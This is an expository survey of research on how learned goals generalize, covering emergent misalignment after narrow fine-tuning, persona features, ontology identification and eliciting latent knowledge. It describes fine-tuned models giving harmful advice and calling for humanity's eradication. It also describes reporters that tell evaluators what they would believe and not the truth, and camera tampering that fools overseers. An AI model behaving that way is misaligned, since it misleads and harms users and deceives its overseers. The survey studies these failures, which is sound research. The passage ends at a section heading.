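The same problem arises for features that don't follow a bell curve. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent continuous features, there are infinitely many other sets of features that mix all the originals but have the same distribution. The proof stretches each feature until it follows a bell curve, rotates them as in the example above, and then undoes the stretching. They also trained over 12,000 models with methods meant to learn *disentangled* features, each tracking one underlying factor. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the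 choice of method.

The codes (s, b) and (u, v) separate the same objects, so they leave the same goals open to a learner that can use any rule. But the choice of code can affect which of those goals the learner picks. Suppose training shows that a large, bright object (s = b = 1) is good. A learner that prefers single-feature goals would choose "large" or "bright" if its code is (s, b). If its code is (u, v), it would choose u, which combines size and brightness, because v is zero for this object.

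The scale of a feature matters too. For example, a learner might score objects by a weighted sum of their features. It starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them by gradient descent until the training object scores 1.

| Code | Code of the training object | Learned weights | Score of a large object of average brightness | Score of a bright object of average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, b) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
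| (s, 3b) | (1, 3) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both codes can express the same weighted sums, so the consistent sets are identical. Yet the second learner's goal depends mostly on brightness, because its code gives brightness larger numbers. Switching from (s, b) to (u, v) would not affect this kind of learner, because the switch is a rotation, which preserves the lengths of codes and the angles between them.

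More information about the data can narrow the choice of features. Suppose a second batch of images comes from a room where the lighting doubles the spread of brightness but doesn't affect size. In that batch, u and v are no longer independent, because their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A network whose features must be independent in both batches would therefore have to separate size from brightness. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved a more general result in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2020). If the distribution of the features changes enough with some other observed variable, such as the time or a class label, the data determine the features up to simple transformations. In the example, these transformations include rescaling, which was enough to change the learner's goal.

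In later work, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts of interest rather than every underlying feature. They define a concept as a subspace of the underlying features and prove that sufficiently varied datasets can determine these concepts. This makes it more realistic to find a particular concept in a network, but it does not settle which concept the goal depends on.

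### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model has already learned many features from large amounts of text before developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can therefore change the model's behaviour on subjects the smaller dataset doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, it sometimes gave violent or dangerous advice and called for the eradication of humanity in conversations unrelated to programming.

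Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears in prompts and content outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and does not merely reflect a loss of ability. A model that learns to give bad medical advice meets this definition if it also starts to praise dictators, but not if it only gives more bad medical advice.

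The insecure code fits at least two objectives, a narrow one of writing insecure code and a broad one of doing harm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggests that the code's apparent purpose matters as well as the code itself. *Follow the Gradient* also describes one explanation, that models generalize broadly because the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, fits the data better and had more influence on the model's original training.

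### Distance from the training data

Another explanation does not require the model to have learned any general goal of doing harm. Take again a learner that scores by a weighted sum over fixed features. One step of gradient descent on training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ changes its score for a new input x by

$$\Delta g(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x)$$

where η is the step size and $e_i$ is the learner's error on example i. If the errors are all equal to e, this becomes $\eta\,n\,e\,\mu\cdot\varphi(x)$, where μ is the average code of the training examples. The new behaviour therefore spreads most to the inputs whose codes are most like that average. A language model's features also change during fine-tuning, so the formula is only a rough guide.

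Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar pattern in real models. They fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, chosen because a model could plausibly give a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal code was from the average code of the fine-tuning prompts:

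$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(\varphi(x), \mu)$$

Prompts that were closer to the training data before fine-tuning tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models, so prompts close to the training data had not been much more likely to produce harmful answers before fine-tuning.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The scores came from another language model, whose ratings correlated at 0.60 with those of human raters.

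More open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, so open-endedness could explain part of the correlation for those datasets. The insecure-code dataset showed no strong tendency of this kind.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful medical advice as computer functions that return the advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. They also reformatted a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also causes emergent misalignment. The code versions produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment than advice versions with nearly the same content. An objective like "do harm" does not mention format, but its effect could still depend on format if the model treats writing code that returns bad advice as a different kind of task from giving the advice.

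### Is there one direction for misalignment?

If all these datasets taught the same goal, they might change the model's internal activity in the same way. Earlier work supported this by finding that models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice had very similar *misalignment directions*. A misalignment direction is a model's average internal activity over misaligned answers minus its average over aligned answers.

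Li and colleagues compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found that the similarity depends on the datasets.

| Fine-tuning datasets compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
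| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased it to 15.3%.

Evidence for a shared mechanism comes mostly from similar datasets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much they contributed to each misalignment direction. Of 368 candidates, three were in the top five for every dataset. When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model, misaligned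 answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports advice. These rates come from only nine prompts. All three datasets consist of harmful advice, so insecure code could still cause misalignment through a different mechanism.

### The persona explanation

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on a different character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a dataset of insecure code is evidence about which character would write such answers, and a malicious character would also behave badly on other tasks. If the users in the dataset request the insecure code for educational purposes, the same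 answers are evidence for a helpful teacher. The goal the model learns therefore depends partly on human concepts, because the model learned the characters from human writing.

There is good evidence that human-recognizable features can control a network's behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a network that control its character traits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features that fine-tuning had strengthened or weakened and whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, sarcasm or refusal.

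One such feature was described as a harmful jailbreak persona. Increasing it in an aligned Gemma model made up to 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Suppressing a single feature could reduce misalignment in a fine-tuned model to about 1%. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such an effect. However, only about a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, and how much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. In another Gemma model, the three most effective features produced different kinds of misalignment, such as declarations of world domination and rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

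The features that an autoencoder finds are not unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained large autoencoders with different random seeds on the same activity from a Llama model, and only about 30% of the features matched. So a feature that controls misalignment, though it does affect the network's behaviour, is not necessarily one of the network's basic units.

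Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The meaning of the training data was therefore not enough on its own. Either the question-and-answer structure or the phrasing of model-written text also matters, and the experiment does not show which.

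Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because models prompted to act evil behave differently from fine-tuned ones. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75. In the original models, it was −0.08 with an instruction to be evil and +0.43 with eight examples of evil answers. But an instruction to be evil applies equally to every prompt. A persona learned only for certain contexts could grow stronger as a prompt gets closer to those contexts, which would produce the same negative correlation. The result therefore counts only against a single evil persona that is active everywhere.

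Models can learn to confine misalignment to a particular context. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice, and every training prompt included an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. On other questions, 12% to 23% of the models' answers were misaligned when the prompt included this instruction, compared with at most 1% when it didn't.

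For one model, rephrasing the instruction reduced the rate from 21.8% to 10% or 11%. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the instruction's meaning, not its wording. But the rephrased versions still named the same two tags. In a second test, the training prompts asked for answers that begin with "it looks like a duck", and all the variations kept the word "duck". The model could therefore have relied on a few familiar words.

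### Predicting side effects from human psychology

If training selects humanlike characters, traits that go together in people should also go together in models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested this by strengthening 24 traits, one at a time, in three language models and measuring how the others changed. For ordinary fine-tuning, predictions from human psychology had a rank correlation of 0.32 with these side effects. For each model, results from the other two, fine-tuned on the same data, predicted the side effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

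Some side effects were the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Training on cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. The side effects also depended on the training method. The correlation between the side effects of reinforcement learning and those of fine-tuning on examples was only 0.42, and the persona selection model does not explain this difference. Hunter and colleagues call that model "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive".

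Much of the change had little to do with the trait they were training. The average side effect of training on other traits correlated at 0.58 with the side effect of training on a new one. In one Qwen model, these average changes closely followed the difference between the model and its *base model*, the version from before its developers trained it to be an assistant. This suggests that fine-tuning on almost anything may partly undo the assistant training. But this cannot be the main cause of emergent misalignment, because models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on aligned answers to the same prompts as the harmful answers showed almost no increase in misalignment.

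### How robust is the effect?

Some findings about emergent misalignment have turned out to depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, training on harmful advice could make the model misaligned again. They also found that sudden changes in the network's internal parameters, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with it. They reproduced emergent misalignment itself, but studied only one original model.

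The usual measurement also hides differences between models. Most studies ask a model the same eight questions and report what share of its answers are misaligned. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned 8 models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Scores on the standard eight questions tracked the overall amount of change well (rank correlation 0.84). But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible result. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on the standard questions but increased discriminatory answers by 0.18.

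Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the change in the Ministral model may reflect lost ability, and the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on the Qwen model because it left out part of that model's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they did not measure how much results vary between runs.

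### Human terms or the model's own terms

These differences make it hard to describe the result of fine-tuning as one goal, such as "do harm". An objective should also lead to consistent choices between outcomes, as it did in Brown and Young's maze agents, but these language-model studies mostly score answers to separate questions. A model could give harmful answers to prompts that resemble its training data without trying to cause harm.

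Human concepts clearly help explain how the behaviour generalizes. An educational purpose can prevent the effect, and features with descriptions such as "harmful jailbreak persona" can cause or suppress it. The distance measure is consistent with this, because a model's internal representation can include concepts like harm and deception. Two prompts may be close together in that representation partly because both invite a malicious answer.

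But how similar things seem to a person is not enough to predict what the model will do. Changing advice into code preserves most of its meaning to a person, yet it halved the effect. Li and colleagues also added one or a few random tokens (words or word fragments) to the ends of the eight standard questions. These additions should hardly matter to a person, but they changed how harmful the answers were by an average of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model.

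Distance from the training data did not predict these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. Li and colleagues then used the 822 original prompts to find the direction in the original model's code that best predicted harm after fine-tuning. That direction predicted the effect of the random tokens with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The model's features therefore contained information about where harmful behaviour would appear that neither the prompts' meaning nor their distance from the training data captured. Finding the direction required harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so designers could not have used it to predict the result before fine-tuning.

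## Goals defined over abstract concepts

People usually want something to be true of the world, for example that a diamond is still in its vault. A learner with a world model can have such goals too if, like Hibbard's agent, it scores what its model implies about the world rather than the picture it receives.

Defining goals over abstract concepts rules out many rivals to the intended goal. Photographs of the diamond in the same place by daylight and by lamplight may share almost no pixel values, but a goal that depends only on the diamond's location must score them equally. A learner restricted to such variables cannot end up with a goal like "bright in the green channel". It can also express the goal of having the diamond in the vault even when a hacked camera would show one there anyway, which no function of the picture can express.

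But a good model of the world includes the camera. Suppose the learner's model covers two facts, whether the diamond is there and whether the camera works, and a hacked camera always shows a diamond. In training the camera works, and the designers label the diamond's presence good and its absence bad. Four goals fit:

| Goal | Diamond there, camera hacked | Diamond gone, camera hacked |
|---|---|---|
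| The diamond is there | good | bad |
| The picture shows a diamond | good | good |
| The diamond is there and the camera works | bad | bad |
| The diamond is there exactly when the camera works | bad | good |

If the learner's goals were defined over pictures, the only one consistent with its training would be the sensor goal of making the camera show the diamond. Defining goals over concepts makes the intended goal consistent too, but doesn't rule out the sensor goal, because what the camera shows is also a fact about the world. A richer model would also include the people watching the screen, which would add the goal of making them believe that the diamond is there.

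There is a further difficulty. "Diamond" is a variable in the designers' model, and the learner's model may not have one.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that people's values are a function of the things in their models of the world, such as people, trees and cars, which they infer from what they see. People care about things they will never find out. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and a convincing lie would not give her what she wants. Her values are therefore not a function of her sense data, or of her own estimate of how things stand. They are not a function of molecules or quantum fields either, since people valued things long before anyone had heard of them.

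Wentworth models such a person as an idealized agent that has a causal model of the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent only needs to know what difference its action makes to its utility, not the total, so its utility can depend on people it has never thought about.

The variables in a person's model of the world may not match anything outside it. For example, someone can value the happiness of ghosts even if ghosts don't exist. "Tree", on the other hand, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a very different model could recognize this pattern.

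Feedback does not solve the problem, because it is based only on her estimates. Suppose an AI shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. She ranks such a world low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but otherwise she does not notice the genocide. Her rankings fit "no genocide in the news" better than "no genocide". The AI could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects. Her model of the world might not include some actions at all, just as a premodern person's would not have included genetic engineering.

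Her choices also reveal nothing about how much she values things they cannot affect, such as a distant stranger's happiness.

An AI that tries to help her will therefore inherit her mistakes about the world if it uses her model, but a better model may lack the variables that her values depend on. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in her model, and to define "correspond".

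A missing counterpart is sometimes a minor problem. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts can stop leaving food out for them and keep the rest of her values. The discovery is harder for someone who keeps her promises because she thinks the dead are watching. She would have to work out what reasons she still has to keep them, and she might not trust her first reaction.

Wentworth took the name from posts by Abram Demski, and it covers several problems that need separate solutions:

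- A person cannot examine a whole world, so someone has to say what it would mean to apply her values more thoroughly than she can.
- Designers have to give an AI the goal of serving her values without first writing those values down.
- Her behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.
- The AI's model may lack the variables that her values depend on.
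- An AI that correctly identifies her values might still change them into something easier to satisfy.

Wentworth's argument is mostly about the missing variables, and partly about the human's limited ability to evaluate whole worlds. A perfect translation between the human's model and the AI's would supply the variables but would not stop the AI from manipulating the human.

A person does not have to understand the AI's model to benefit from it. A patient, for example, can believe that her doctor judges her illness better than she does. This suggests that the AI's estimates should track the things the person cares about, by her own account of what tracking them would involve. Requiring them to match her own estimates would only reward the AI for fooling her.

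### The diamond maximizer

Human values are complicated, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty of giving them to an agent comes from the values themselves and how much comes from directing an agent at any goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on AI alignment, therefore uses a goal that seems precise. An agent with unlimited computing power has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. Its programmers may still not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or how the agent's model represents it.

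The article first considers AIXI, an idealized agent whose hypotheses are all the programs that could turn its actions into its observations. One of these programs might contain a detailed model of every atom, but nothing marks where the model is or what format it uses. So programmers can attach a goal only to the program's output, a stream of predicted sensor readings, and a delusion box could satisfy any such goal.

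Giving the agent's model a fixed format seems to solve this. Arbital's next agent considers only universes made of classical, indivisible atoms, and its model lists each atom's type and the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so a short program can count the type-6 atoms with exactly four type-6 neighbours.

The real universe is not made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can express is that an enormous computer in a universe of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict what we would see the agent do.

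The agent's goal fitted everything the programmers knew, but its hypothesis class contained no goal about real diamonds. This is as much a failure of values as of belief, because an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that does not care what happens in them.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, and would count those. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and has no formula for it. A realistic agent would need to rebind its goal long before it discovered new physics, because it would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings, switch to atoms only for chemistry, and perhaps find a more efficient way to represent diamonds partway through training.

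Arbital suggests searching the new model for something with the right structure, such as objects bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, or for whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. If there are several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model.

A commenter on the article objects that this difficulty comes from the toy example, which tempts people to write the definition of diamond into the model by hand. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could use the same method again after its physics changed, but still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. The objection is good against hand-written definitions, but an agent that learns from labelled pictures may come to value either the cause of the pictures or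 the pictures themselves.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is not defined in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a procedure for handling such crises in small models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

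The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state $s$ then inherits the expected utility of its old counterparts:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also uses a map $\psi$ in the other direction, and asks that each model be able to do the other's work:

$$T_1^x \approx \psi\,T_0^x\,\phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi$$

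Under the first condition, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give the new model's own prediction. Under the second, the two models should predict the same sensor readings. Both conditions also apply with the models exchanged. A search adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. In the best of ten searches, the map from new locations to old ones matched each end with the same end, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle location almost evenly between the old second and third.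 The translated goal gives the right end a score of 1 and every other location 0, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

The goal of standing at the right end carries over easily to the new model because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been to stand in the second location, the same map would give the new second location a score of 1 and the middle location a score of 0.503. The 0.503 comes from matching the two models' predictions, not from anyone deciding that the middle was half as good.

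This reliance on predictions seriously limits the procedure. Suppose the old model has one state with a real diamond and another with a fake, and swapping the two states would leave every prediction unchanged. Swapping them in the map then leaves the mismatch unchanged too, so the procedure cannot determine which new state contains the real diamond. The procedure also always returns a map, even if the old goal was about ghosts and the new model has nothing like them.

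De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It takes too much computation to be practical for large models, its search can get stuck in different local optima, and it requires both models to have the same sensors and actions.

### Telling the truth or telling people what they would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether training could find the translation. They imagine an AI that operates a building called the SmartVault to protect a diamond. A network called the predictor predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose video people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one that replaces the diamond with a fake would look fine on camera.

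The predictor must represent the swap in some way to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, but at least two different reporters would get all of these cases right.

The *direct translator* computes its answer from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have one variable for every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which description covers it. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The two reporters disagree only where a person would be fooled. If people make mistakes in the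 training answers, the simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues test remedies through a thought experiment in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a possible situation where it would produce the simulator. Some remedies improve the data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. AI assistants could teach people more science, but gradient descent may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any process that people can follow. People could also adopt the best predictive model as their own, but it might not contain anything they recognize as a diamond.

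Other remedies make the simulator harder to learn. A penalty on length counts against the simulator because it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the translator may grow with the predictor, so the simulator is the shorter of the two if the predictor is large enough. It is harder to find a case where a penalty on computing time fails, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever dataset would make this penalty work.

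A third penalty applies to reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show, so the translator can answer earlier. The counterexample is a robber who first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is hacked, it is settled that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as either fact is clear will report that the diamond is safe.

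These counterexamples only have to be possible, so they do not show that a real network would learn to simulate people. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### Attempts since 2021

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals from a contest on this problem, including one to reward reporters for being sensitive to what actually happens. For example, two worlds can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it in the other. The simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while the translator can give different ones. However, a reporter could also vary its answers between the worlds without correctly reporting whether the diamond is safe.

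*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the center's later approach, which looks for differences in the mechanism behind a prediction. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If the predictor outputs the same picture through a different mechanism, that is a warning sign, even if nobody can explain the mechanism in human terms.

Friedl and colleagues have since made the difficulty more precise. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. They prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator. Their result about ambiguous training environments implies that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator.

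Their example is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent might learn to predict what the engineer would say, and then approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and it does not rule out methods that select some capable agents over others, for instance by examining their internal workings. Because the theorem assumes shared variables, it does not apply to the case of the missing diamond.

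Another line of work uses no human answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching or exceeding human supervision on various tasks, including training a general assistant. Its method searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Correct labels have these properties, but so may labels that track something else, such as what a particular person believes.

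In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods on data where this matters, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from an easy task and had to generalize to a harder one.

When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the researchers used a prompt asking whether political statements were true, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. The methods' confidence was also about as high on normative political claims, which have no agreed answer, as on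 maths.

Some results were better. Two unsupervised methods did at least about as well as usual on maths after training only on wrong solutions. In the larger model, a classifier trained only on easy comparisons of numbers distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones fairly well, scoring 0.87 where chance is 0.5, but it scored 0.67 in the smaller model. Combining several methods helped only partly, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model. They warn that a failure of this kind could go unnoticed where nobody has the right answers.

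In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) train a model on flawed feedback but describe the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was.

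Models trained without the description agreed with 47.9% of wrong answers. Models trained with it agreed with 21.6% on average when the evaluator was described as not suggestible at all. The result varied widely, and the model learned to use the description in six of nine training runs. In a second experiment, which used slanted articles for training, the method raised the share of even-handed political answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the original model's 82.0% before this training.

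The addition experiment is a weak test of the vault problem. When the evaluator was only mildly suggestible, true answers received more reward than agreement, so the model had seen feedback that favoured the right answer. In the vault problem, no evaluator can check the hard cases. A model told to expect an ideal evaluator might still simulate a very careful person, who could also miss the theft.

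As of 2026, some methods elicit true answers in many ordinary cases, but no method reliably distinguishes what is true from what humans believe when the two differ.

### Cases nobody considered

The vault problem assumes that the question has a right answer, but Arbital describes cases where this is doubtful. Suppose an agent that learned about carbon before it knew of neutrons discovers carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as common carbon but has two more neutrons. Its goal does not specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. Knowing every fact about their brains would not settle how much to care about them. On this view, redefining a concept in terms of smaller parts can decide a question of value.

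Christiano and colleagues think that an AI can be safe without answering such questions. Suppose the AI thinks in terms of physical fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair she sat in a minute ago. If someone has replaced the chair piece by piece, it may be debatable whether it is the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. An object that a machine built atom by atom clearly did not grow on a plant, even if it is unclear whether the object is a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues would ask the AI how things came to be as they are, and they expect the answers to be enough to detect tampering.

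Even a mistaken concept can support some answers of this kind. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present if the guests had infected one another, but not if someone had poisoned them. They admit the boundaries are fuzzier here.

An AI could then choose only plans whose outcomes are clear. They argue that something has already gone wrong if it is no longer clear whether people are alive and well.

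It is harder to explain how the AI would identify the clear cases. Suppose a reporter never outputs a wrong "yes", and training can always extend it to at least one case beyond those people can label. Adding each new case to the training data and repeating the process could in principle decide every case, including those that depend on people's values, even though the original labels contained no information about those values. One reply is that a concept need not have an answer in every case, and the reporter can stop where the concept's meaning doesn't determine one.

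But where to stop can also depend on values. If someone replaced a diamond with its mirror image, molecule for molecule, its owner would have no reason to mind. A mirror-image loaf of bread would look and weigh the same, but people could not digest most of it. Someone who had never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed might call both objects unchanged, and the AI could not infer from her earlier answers that only the change to the bread mattered to her.

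Christiano and colleagues would leave the hard questions to people's future selves, whom the AI would keep safe while they learn. This approach depends heavily on those future selves being free of interference. Suppose someone asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because the people asking have no better one. They treat the danger that an AI could steer people's development in this way as a separate problem.

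## When two learners must share a concept

A reporter can translate an AI's internal state into human terms only if that state determines the answers. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which it must. The paper starts from a worry Quine made famous, that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. It proves that if one learner's concept meets two conditions, and another learner makes the same predictions and has variables that fully explain them, then those variables determine the concept.

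### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models assign the same probabilities to the values of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. But Alice explains the observables with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with $\Lambda^B$, and the two may look nothing alike.

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the observables if it accounts for everything they have to do with each other:

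$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

For example, two batches of flips of the same coin are related only through the coin's bias. Many heads in the first batch are evidence of a bias toward heads, which makes many heads in the second more likely. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

A latent variable is *redundant* over the observables if each of them is enough to work it out:

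$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The standard example, which meets them approximately, is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any fairly large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Chaotic motion destroys most other correlations between chunks that are far enough apart, so once the temperature is known, their detailed states are nearly independent.

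Either condition can hold without the other. A complete record of every molecule mediates between two chunks, but nobody could reconstruct it from one chunk. "Above freezing" is easy to determine from either chunk, but leaves out most of what they share. Psychologists face the first case when they explain correlated test scores by an underlying factor. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) points out that the factor remains indeterminate even when the number of factors is known and a rotation has been chosen.

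### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

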